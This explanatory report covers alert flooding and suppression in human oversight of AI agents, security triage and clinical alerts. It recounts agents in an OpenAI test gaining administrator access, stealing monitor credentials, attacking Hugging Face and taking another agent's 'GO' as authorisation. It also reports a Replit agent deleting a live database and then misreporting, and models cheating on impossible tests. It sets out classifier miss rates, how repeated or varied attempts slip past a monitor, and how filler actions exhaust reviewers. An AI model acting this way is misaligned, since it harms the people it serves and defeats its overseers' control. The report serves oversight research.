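According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. The timeline puts the theft of those secrets at 14:43, so a pause half an hour after the alert would have come before it.

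The new rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders knew what the agents were doing and let them continue, so the alert was not an ordinary false positive. The rule would have helped only if an unauthorised message board counted as a severe violation. OpenAI says it is now defining which behaviours require escalation, and its list includes unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

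Most of what the public knows about these missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May sighting, the June alert and the 5 July decisions.

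### The Tumbler Ridge account

A threshold can also stop a case after a person has reviewed it. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

OpenAI confirmed this in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to law enforcement. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", so it did not meet the threshold for referral. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) gives that threshold as an "imminent and credible risk of serious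 physical harm to others".

The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that some employees urged the company to notify Canadian authorities. Its leaders decided against this, according to Israel National News' summary of the report. The detector had therefore worked, but the employees who wanted to notify the authorities did not have the final say.

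OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A case can now qualify for referral even if the user never mentions a target, method or time, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the same account today, it would refer it.

She also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria "several months ago", which suggests some of the changes came before the shooting. A looser threshold doesn't affect a case that reviewers have already closed unless somebody reopens it. Canadian officials later asked OpenAI to review cases it had previously flagged, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026).

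The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News. A warning in June 2025 might have led them to act again, or it might have added little to what they knew.

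### The case against reporting more

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued the company over the failure in September 2026 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The claims are untested, and the case centres on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

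Some experts think a legal duty to report more would do harm. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that a low threshold for reporting could expose innocent people to police investigations. He also doubts that the duty could be confined to chatbots, since emails, text messages and stored documents pass through technology companies too. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*) that mandatory reporting would add to existing concerns about how much sensitive information these companies hold.

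Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the same university, expects more users to be wrongly flagged. He told CityNews that automated reporting of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their own child in the bath.

The low base rate supports these worries, since very few of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users are planning a murder. With 500 million users, a referral rule that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would send the police 5,000 reports about harmless people. Human review can remove many of these, but a reviewer who sees only the chat has to tell a plan from a story, a fantasy or a bad joke.

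Geist's objection is stronger against a law that simply lowers the threshold than against OpenAI's own change, which lets reviewers consider more than whether the user spelled out a plan. He thinks the public should judge a company by its procedures and whether it followed them, which would require the company to publish them.

OpenAI has so far published little that would let outsiders judge whether it reports too many people to law enforcement or too few. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Outsiders would need to know how many accounts the reviewers considered and what the police found when they followed up the referrals. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter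 limits for teens asking about firearms*.

### Agents that do not report failures or ask for help

Many users learn what an agent has done mainly from the agent's own summary. If the summary leaves out a failure, there may be no other alert. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, and a user who believed it might not have tried.

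OpenAI tested a simple form of this problem for the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 by removing the images from a set of questions about images. The right response was to point out that they were missing. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave a confident answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Training can evidently reduce the problem a great deal, but a missing image is easy to detect. An agent that has misunderstood a task may not detect that there is a failure to report.

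Agents also persist with tasks that they should hand back. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks in which the tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5 passed by cheating in more than half of the tasks, but in only about one in ten when it had an explicit way to stop and flag the task for a person. The option helped some other models less, but the result suggests that some agents fail to ask for help partly because they have no clear way to do so.

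The OpenAI incident is an extreme case of the same tendency. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

Some agents did ask for help or permission, but they asked other agents. The message board began in May with a note from an agent whose task needed a file that it couldn't reach. In July, another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover an attack on an outside company. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had hesitated treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

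Other agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to join in. OpenAI quotes their reasoning but mentions no case of one alerting a person, and they may have had no way to do so. A message to staff on 10 July might have stopped the attack, whereas a refusal only kept one agent out of it.

OpenAI says it is now training its models to identify broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely. It also wants them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, such as other agents. But an agent rewarded for stopping may stop too often, and one that asks about every small doubt will add to the flood of prompts that people already approve without reading.

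### Why suppression is hard to measure

An organisation can measure flooding by counting the alerts in a queue and timing the reviews. To measure suppression, it needs another way of finding real problems so that it can count those for which no alert arrived.

A busy alarm that fails completely is fairly easy to spot. In the earlier example of agents that take 10,000 actions a day, the detector raises about 500 false alarms and 9 real ones. If it broke, the queue would drop from 509 alerts to none, and the reviewer would probably notice within hours. But if a badly written rule muted only the nine real alerts, the queue would fall to 500. If the false alarms occur independently, their number would typically vary by about 22 from day to day, so nobody could detect the loss from the total.

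A detector that seldom fires is harder to check. Suppose real problems occur once a month on average, and a working detector catches all of them and raises no false alarms. It would still be silent in about 37% of months because no problem occurred. If a manager initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the detector is broken, one silent month should raise that to about 23%, and three in a row should raise it to about 69%.

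That calculation assumes that real problems occur about once a month, but nobody knows the rate for a new kind of agent. If problems occur once in ten years, even a working detector would probably stay quiet for three months, so the silence is almost no evidence of whether it is broken. To find out, the manager would need to plant a test case that should make the detector fire.

Collections of past incidents can't fill the gap, because most suppressed warnings become known only after serious harm. If the agents had given up before they reached Hugging Face, the sighting in May and the alert in June might never have become public. A muted alert about a folder that turned out not to matter might never become public either.

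Organizations often learn about a problem from outsiders. Target heard about its breach from the Justice Department, and FirstEnergy's operators took phone calls about failing lines while their own screens showed no alarms. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July.

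## AI filters that decide which alerts people see

An automated filter reduces the number of alerts people have to review by closing or blocking cases before anyone reads them. But when it clears a harmful case by mistake, it suppresses a warning and nobody learns of the error.

In their survey of alert screening, Ndichu and colleagues describe the aim as missing as few real threats as possible while removing a required share of the alerts. A false alarm that gets through takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but the damage from an attack that the filter wrongly dismisses has no upper limit. According to the survey, security centres typically tolerate a filter that misses up to 2% of real threats. At a 2% miss rate, a company that faces ten threats a year could miss one every five years, and a company that faces 10,000 could miss 200 a year.

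### How auto mode divides the work

Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions in place of the user, sorts those actions into three tiers. The first contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one that allows every `python` command, because they would let the most dangerous commands through unchecked. The second tier contains edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo later. Actions in these two tiers go ahead immediately. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to an AI model that Anthropic calls a classifier.

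The classifier first answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this quick check. If the classifier flags one, it reads the same material again and reasons about it before allowing or blocking the action.

Anthropic's classifier works only from the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't sway the result. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions.

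In the case of the programmer's log deletion, the classifier would receive the request to free some disk space and the command to delete `/srv/shop/logs`, but not what the agent found in the folder, so it could not determine whether the folder holds last week's payments. It should still block the command, because the programmer never mentioned that folder and the classifier's rules treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it.

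After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and takes none of the user's time. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask. A user who is asked has to judge prompts by hand, which Anthropic's 1,053 testers did badly, but the run of blocks should at least warn the user that something is wrong.

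### What the second check saves and what it lets through

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for both checks together. It measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

Suppose agents send the classifier 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. The lower half of the table uses the miss rates for the 52 real actions.

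| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| *Of 100,000 actions:* | | |
| Safe actions blocked, of 99,900 | about 8,490 | about 400 |
| Dangerous actions blocked, of 100 | about 93 | 83 |
| Precision | about 1% | 17% |

The second check removes about 8,090 false alarms but lets through about 10 more dangerous actions, or one for every 780 or so false alarms removed.

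Whether that is a good exchange depends on what would happen without the second check. A person reading everything the quick check flagged, at a minute each, would need 143 hours. To stop as many dangerous actions as the second check does, that person would have to recognise 89% of those flagged, when only about one flagged case in 92 is dangerous. Few people could stay that accurate for 143 hours. However, someone who handles one important server and sees three flagged commands a week might well do better than the second check.

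The base rate in this example is an assumption. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, precision with both checks would be about 2%. The false-alarm and miss rates also come from different datasets, and staff at an AI company may use the agent differently from other people.

The miss rate is especially uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed nine (17%). The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

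In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix that did more good than harm.

The three-block limit gives only partial protection against an agent that keeps trying. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent that made three attempts in a row would get at least one through 43% of the time. The attempts probably aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks a deletion once is likely to block a similar deletion again. An agent that tries a different method each time therefore has a better chance of getting one through than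 an agent that repeats the same method.

### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic later paid for, or at least took part in, two outside tests and reported the results in August 2026. In the first, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

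Anthropic warns that 7% is not the classifier's miss rate in ordinary use, because these attacks were built to defeat it. The company does not give a false-alarm rate for the stronger version, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from telling attacks from harmless actions more accurately and how much from blocking more actions overall.

In the second test, a company called Trajectory Labs ran 72 situations ten times each. In each situation, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the filter, because the models resisted almost all of the attacks without it. In bypass mode, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models.

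In tests of OpenAI's Codex, 19% of the attacks succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol ran with full access, and 5.8% succeeded with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on. The reviewer therefore prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may be out of date.

Anthropic also reports that since mid-May, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, have included a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective. But false alarms alone could account for that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 safe actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

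### Closing alerts in security centres

Filters in security centres usually close alerts about events that have already happened. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes one such filter, which the security company Sophos runs for its customers.

AACT learns from what analysts do. For each new alert, it calculates how often over the past day, week and month analysts investigated alerts of the same type or involving the same user or machine. A model then estimates the probability that an analyst would investigate the new alert, and AACT closes it if the probability is below a threshold. The rest go to the analysts in order of priority.

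Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Analysts checked a sample of the alerts it would have closed, and based on that sample, it wrongly closed an estimated 1.36% of the alerts that warranted an investigation. In a separate set of 1.2 million Sophos alerts, analysts had investigated about 13%. If a similar share of the 3.1 million warranted an investigation, AACT wrongly closed roughly 5,700 alerts. One attack often sets off several alerts, though, and in all but two of the wrong closures that Turcotte and colleagues identified, AACT passed on another alert about the same incident.

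AACT has a longer record of live use than most such filters, though two of its three authors worked at Sophos. The 1.36% figure measures disagreement with analysts, so it would not include any attack that AACT closed and the analysts would have closed too.

Newer filters use language models that search a company's logs before they close an alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of organising such a search. The test used 1,247 alerts from a simulated four-day attack, and the attacker had caused 225 of them. All five methods ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so newer models may do better. The best method wrongly closed 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70%.

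Many of the errors came from searches that found nothing. One method closed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Asking an agent to review its own decision added more errors than it fixed. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

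Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to avoid these failures. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, a second challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. AIDA closes an alert only if it has found positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it. It closed 82% of all alerts and missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts.

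The improvement is impressive, but Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying failures on these same alerts. The attack alerts were also unusually easy to separate from the harmless ones. Two types of web-server error accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a one-line rule that escalated every such error would have missed 2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. That rule would probably fail on a busy public website, where ordinary visitors cause the same errors.

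Attack alerts also made up 18% of the sample, whereas only 0.01% of alerts were linked to a successful attack at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied. AIDA wrongly escalated about 1% of the harmless alerts. If it did the same at that base rate, fewer than 1% of its escalations would be real.

A filter can do more than close a case or raise the alarm. The system in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* can also return a verdict of "uncertain" or go back to the logs once more. However, the model that gives the verdict reads only another model's summary of the evidence, so if the summary leaves out an important login, the verdict can't reflect it.

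*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay et al., 2025) also divides the work among several agents. One agent assigns each alert to one or more of seven types of investigation, others query the company's systems, and another combines the evidence. CORTEX escalates the alert if any investigation finds a reason to act. Its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but the median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds.

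*CORTEX* gives no miss rate in its results tables, which is a serious gap for a system that closes alerts. The paper also states that it calculates its 14.2% false-positive rate on alerts that the system judged not to need action. Read literally, that would mean 14.2% of the closed alerts were real, which would be far worse than the same share of false alarms.

| Filter | Test | Alerts closed | Real threats wrongly closed | Reported by |
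|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACT | Six months of live use | 61% | 1.36% | Turcotte and colleagues |
| AACT | Simulated networks | 95% | 9% | Turcotte and colleagues |
| DeepCASE | Simulated networks | 90% | 33%, or 7% of those it scored | Turcotte and colleagues |
| Best of five simple methods | Simulated attack | about 89% | 40% | Tsegai and colleagues |
| AIDA | Same simulated attack | 82% | 3.1% | Tsegai and colleagues |
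| CORTEX | Recorded investigations | not given | not given | Wei and colleagues |

DeepCASE is an older filter that groups related alerts so that an analyst can label a whole group at once. Its measured performance depends heavily on who tests it and how. Ndichu and colleagues list its reported results as a 91% cut in workload with almost no underestimated risks, but it missed 33% of attack alerts in the comparison with AACT. DeepCASE had left most of those missed alerts unscored, and a centre that sent unscored alerts to an analyst would miss far fewer attack alerts.

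A learned filter can do worse than chance. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on 1.59 million alerts from simulated networks, which the researchers sorted into 47,064 groups. A trained model chose a quarter of the groups for analysts to review. Its selection contained 6% of the groups linked to attacks, compared with 42% for a ranking by number of alerts and about 25% expected from a random choice. The model's input, little more than the wording of each alert and a rough count, was evidently insufficient.

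Most research on these filters was not done in working security centres, a weakness it shares with the results in the lower rows of the table. Only a small subset of the 87 main studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed tested a system in such a centre. The rest used public or simulated data, in which attacks are usually more common and normal activity is less varied than in real centres.

### Filtering drug alerts

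Hospitals usually filter alerts with fixed rules. The children's hospital mentioned earlier removed its irrelevant drug alerts, and pharmacists then accepted 14% of the remaining ones, up from 7%. The higher rate doesn't show whether any of the removed alerts would have prevented an injury.

The drug allergy alerts that Masud and colleagues studied in Alabama suggest a more precise rule. If the hospital silenced alerts about drugs that the patient had already received, it would remove about 71,000 of the 101,492 alerts a year. But some of those patients had received the drug before anyone recorded the allergy, and that dose may have caused the reaction. A safer rule would silence an alert only if the patient had taken the drug after the allergy was recorded and had no new reaction. It would silence fewer alerts, and the hospital would still need to check how many reactions followed.

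Silencing repeat alerts carries a different risk. If a hospital silences repeat sepsis alerts for eight hours and a nurse wrongly dismisses the first one, the patient can become much worse before the next alert appears.

### Filters compared with tired reviewers

The main argument for a filter is that people get worse at reviewing alerts as the queue grows, while software does not. In the tester study, auto mode's detection rate stayed flat through long sessions, while the testers' rate fell. Filters may also help people read the remaining alerts better, since radiologists in Evans and colleagues' experiment missed fewer cancers when cancers were common. A filter that raises precision from 1% to 17% similarly makes real problems more common in a reviewer's queue.

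It's plausible that analysts catch a larger share of the real attacks in a shorter queue, but this is untested in these systems. Turcotte and colleagues report that Sophos notified its customers of threats faster after it introduced AACT, but they don't report whether analysts caught a larger share of the attacks.

An AI filter may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from the same model family as the agents it checked. Its most common miss was reading too much into a user's request, which is also how many agents come to overreach. This suggests a shared error, though a classifier from another company might misread the same requests.

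Tsegai and colleagues compared five methods that used the same underlying model, and their results give a rough measure of how much the errors of such methods overlap. All five methods missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with about 9 expected if their errors had been independent. Some of those 26 alerts may have been hard for any model, so the shared model may explain only part of the excess. At least one method caught each of the other 199, so the overlap was far from complete.

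A filter trained on people's decisions can also reproduce their mistakes. AACT missed two incidents entirely, both because analysts had labelled the alerts wrongly. The risk is greater where reviewers have stopped reading alerts. Prescribers in Alabama overrode nearly all allergy alerts, including those about life-threatening reactions. A filter trained on those decisions would learn to suppress the life-threatening alerts along with the rest, and its developers could still accurately report that it agreed with prescribers nearly every time.

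If analysts wrongly dismiss one type of alert, a filter that learns from their decisions closes more of that type, and analysts have fewer chances to notice the error. Ndichu and colleagues call this suppression drift and warn that an attacker could use it to create a blind spot. Sophos removes AACT's own closures from the training data so that AACT doesn't learn from them. In one dataset, this removed 728,834 of the 1.2 million alerts. Turcotte and colleagues consider deliberate manipulation unlikely, because an attacker would have to keep producing activity that analysts judge harmless. They expect a skilled attacker to avoid setting off an alert.

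Even without a feedback loop, filters can become less accurate as attacks, software and working habits change. Ndichu and colleagues cite research showing that tests overstate a filter's accuracy when they mix old and new data, because the filter then trains on examples from the period it is supposed to predict. AACT adapts to some changes by relying on analysts' recent decisions, so a new kind of attack can start to affect its scores as soon as analysts begin investigating it. AACT still scores the first few alerts about that attack using older patterns.

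It is less clear whether filters weaken analysts' skill. An analyst who no longer sees routine logins has fewer chances to learn what a normal one looks like, which would make strange ones harder to judge. But closing the hundredth identical backup alert probably teaches very little. None of the tests above measured analysts' skill before and after a filter took over. If AACT suddenly stopped working, Sophos's analysts would need that skill to judge about two and a half times as many alerts as usual, most of them of kinds they had rarely handled since the filter arrived.

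## How many cases to send to a reviewer

Every detector or filter has a threshold that somebody has to set. One way to choose it is to start from how many cases the reviewer has time for. Someone who needs a minute per case can review at most 480 in an eight-hour shift, and each harmless case takes a minute that a dangerous one might have needed.

### Backlogs and delay

In the earlier example of 80 alerts an hour for a reviewer who can handle 60, the backlog keeps growing because a longer queue doesn't make the reviewer faster. The backlog stops growing only when fewer alerts arrive, reviews get shorter or somebody else helps.

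Delays occur even when the reviewer can keep up on average. A reviewer who can handle 60 alerts an hour and receives an average of 54 has six spare minutes an hour, but alerts come in bursts. A queue forms during each burst, and the reviewer can't clear it with spare time from an earlier quiet spell. The busier the reviewer, the less time there is to clear one queue before the next burst.

In the simplest model from queueing theory, alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average. If the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait before a review starts is *u* / (1 − *u*) times the average review time. For reviews that take a minute on average:

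| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 48 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 60 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

Three more alerts an hour barely lengthen the wait when a reviewer is busy half the time, but an increase from 54 to 57 an hour adds ten minutes. These are long-run averages, and a queue that starts a shift empty takes a while to reach them.

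In the model, the reviewer keeps spending a full minute on the average case. But people can also hurry, which keeps the queue short and makes them less careful. The result is missed problems instead of delays, and a manager who watches only the queue won't notice them.

### A reviewer who gets worse with each case

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this second cost. The probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous case depends on how many cases they have already reviewed:

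*r*(*l*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − *s* × max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *l* is the number of cases already reviewed, *C* is the reviewer's capacity, *s* is the reliability lost with each case beyond that capacity, and *r*_min is the minimum reliability. Turan sets *s* to 0.02 and *r*_min to 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes until they have reviewed 25 cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case. After 65 cases, they stop only one dangerous case in five.

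Suppose an agent's actions include 10 dangerous ones. A strict threshold sends the reviewer 20 cases, 7 of them dangerous, and the reviewer stops all 7. A looser threshold sends 100 cases, including all 10 dangerous ones, spread evenly through the queue. The reviewer's average reliability over those 100 cases is 56%, so the reviewer stops about 5.6 of the dangerous actions. The looser threshold flags three more dangerous actions, but it also adds 77 harmless ones, which tire the reviewer before many of the dangerous ones come up.

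By the same formula, a reviewer who read the 20 most suspicious cases before the other 80 would stop about 8.4 dangerous actions, more than under either threshold. Four reviewers who took 25 cases each would stop all 10. Ranking cases by suspicion works well for monitoring reports that can wait a few hours. It helps less with approval prompts, because the agent usually can't continue until its user answers.

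The formula can also estimate how many dangerous actions a reviewer would stop in the earlier example of agents that take 10,000 actions a day. The higher threshold there produced 57 alerts, 7 of them real, and the lower threshold produced 509, 9 of them real. For a single reviewer with a capacity of 25, the formula gives about 5.8 stopped at the higher threshold and 2.4 at the lower one.

That result depends heavily on *r*_min. If a tired reviewer still stopped 65% of dangerous cases instead of 20%, both thresholds would stop about six. Above 65%, the lower threshold would be better. Turan's 20% is an assumption, so an organisation using the model needs to know what share of dangerous cases its own reviewers stop when they are tired.

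### Turan's test on 125 agent actions

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying code to a test system. He chose mostly hard cases and labelled them himself: 42 safe, 52 that needed approval and 31 that the system should block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. He counted the last two groups as dangerous and calculated what share of them would get through at different thresholds.

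| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, safety rises as the system escalates more actions and then falls, because the model assumes that reviewers tire. If their reliability stayed constant, escalating another case could never do harm and the best policy would be to escalate everything. Turan acknowledges that the curve depends on this assumption and calls the curve a modelling result. Experiments show that people's performance can decline over a session, but Turan did not measure how fast it declines for people who review agents' actions.

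The best policy escalates 64% of the actions, so the reviewer sees 80 of the 125 despite having a capacity of only 10. The best share is this high because two-thirds of the actions are dangerous. Any dangerous action that the system doesn't escalate goes ahead, whereas even an exhausted reviewer in the model stops one in five of the dangerous actions they see. When danger is rare, most of the extra cases are harmless, and the best share would probably be much lower.

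The scoring was also weak on these hard cases, where the system had to flag nearly every safe action to catch every dangerous one. Turan looked for the best threshold for a reviewer who never tires, counting a missed action from the "block" group as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy was then to escalate almost everything, so the advice to escalate less comes entirely from the fatigue formula.

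To test how far raters agree about risk, Turan had language models label the actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliant reviewer. No human reviewer took part. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the personas was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time. People may well disagree about such actions too, but a test with three AI personas can't measure how much.

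The model also overestimates fresh reviewers, as Turan acknowledges, because it assumes their performance starts at 100%. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in their sessions. If people miss most dangerous commands from the start, a lighter load would prevent only a small share of the misses.

### A simulated flood

Turan uses the same formula to simulate an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless filler actions. Under a cautious policy that escalates 88% of routine actions, the malicious action gets through 40% of the time after 50 filler actions, and the rate levels off at about 80% after many more. Under a policy that escalates 26% of routine actions, the attacker's success rate stays at zero until about 100 filler actions, then rises to 10% at around 110 and levels off at about 80% by about 250.

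The second policy delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliable period ends after about 28 filler actions under the cautious policy and about 96 under the second, so the attacker needs roughly three and a half times as much filler. That helps if filler is hard to produce or easy to notice, but it would barely slow an agent that can produce hundreds of harmless actions in an hour.

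The simulation also leaves out a weakness of the second policy. The attack's success rate of zero under this policy assumes that the system always escalates the malicious action. But a policy that escalates fewer routine actions has a higher threshold for escalation, so an attacker who can make the malicious action look routine may keep it below the threshold without any filler.

### Teaching a system when to ask

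A threshold on a risk score ignores whether the reviewer would do any better than the system. *Learning to defer* accounts for this by training a system to either decide a case itself or pass it to a person. Earlier methods pass on a case whenever the model is unsure. David Madras and two co-authors proposed learning to defer in 2018 because those methods ignored how well the person performs, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024).

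In its basic form, the system estimates how likely its own answer and the person's are to be right, and defers when the person's answer is at least as likely. Suppose the system estimates a 70% probability that an application for a bank account is honest. If an analyst would judge this kind of application correctly 90% of the time, the system defers. If the analyst would be right only 60% of the time, it decides alone, despite an estimated 30% chance of error. In the case of the programmer's log deletion, a well-trained system would defer, since the programmer may know what is in the folder and the agent lacks that information.

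This rule ignores how many cases each analyst can handle. If one analyst were better than the model and all their colleagues at everything, it would send that analyst every case. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, developed a method called DeCCaF that limits how many cases each person receives. It learns how accurate each analyst is on different kinds of case, then assigns a whole batch at once, such as a day's alerts, so that the team makes the fewest or least costly errors.

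Planning the assignment of several cases at once can produce more accurate decisions than sending each case in turn to the best reviewer available. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case. Ana would judge the first case correctly 95% of the time and the second 90% of the time, while Ben's figures are 90% and 60%. If the first case goes to Ana because she is better at it, Ben gets the second and their average accuracy is 77.5%. If they swap cases, their average accuracy is 90%.

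Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. Of the synthetic applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. A detector raised alerts, and DeCCaF divided them among a model and nine simulated analysts. In the central setting, a missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as wrongly rejecting an honest customer. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios, it beat the main alternative, which sends each case to the best person who can still take more. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random, partly because it couldn't predict which analysts would be right.

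Alves and colleagues point out that better assignment may give the best analyst the hardest cases, making their record look worse than a weaker colleague's. They suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and also reveal changes in how people work.

### Deferring to an expert who tires

DeCCaF assumes that an analyst is as accurate on the hundredth case of the day as on the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its method, FALCON, the expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. The system decides whether to defer based on both the case and the number of cases it has already sent. Because each request makes later ones less valuable, FALCON learns a policy for the whole session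 by trial and error in simulation. The operator can set upper and lower bounds on the share of cases that go to the expert.

On four sets of images, FALCON was 0.9 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method, averaged over all possible splits of the work between the model and the expert. Zhang and colleagues then varied the experts' fatigue on one of the sets. The advantage was 0.8 points with experts who hardly tired and 5 points with experts who tired quickly, so tracking workload helps mainly when fatigue is severe.

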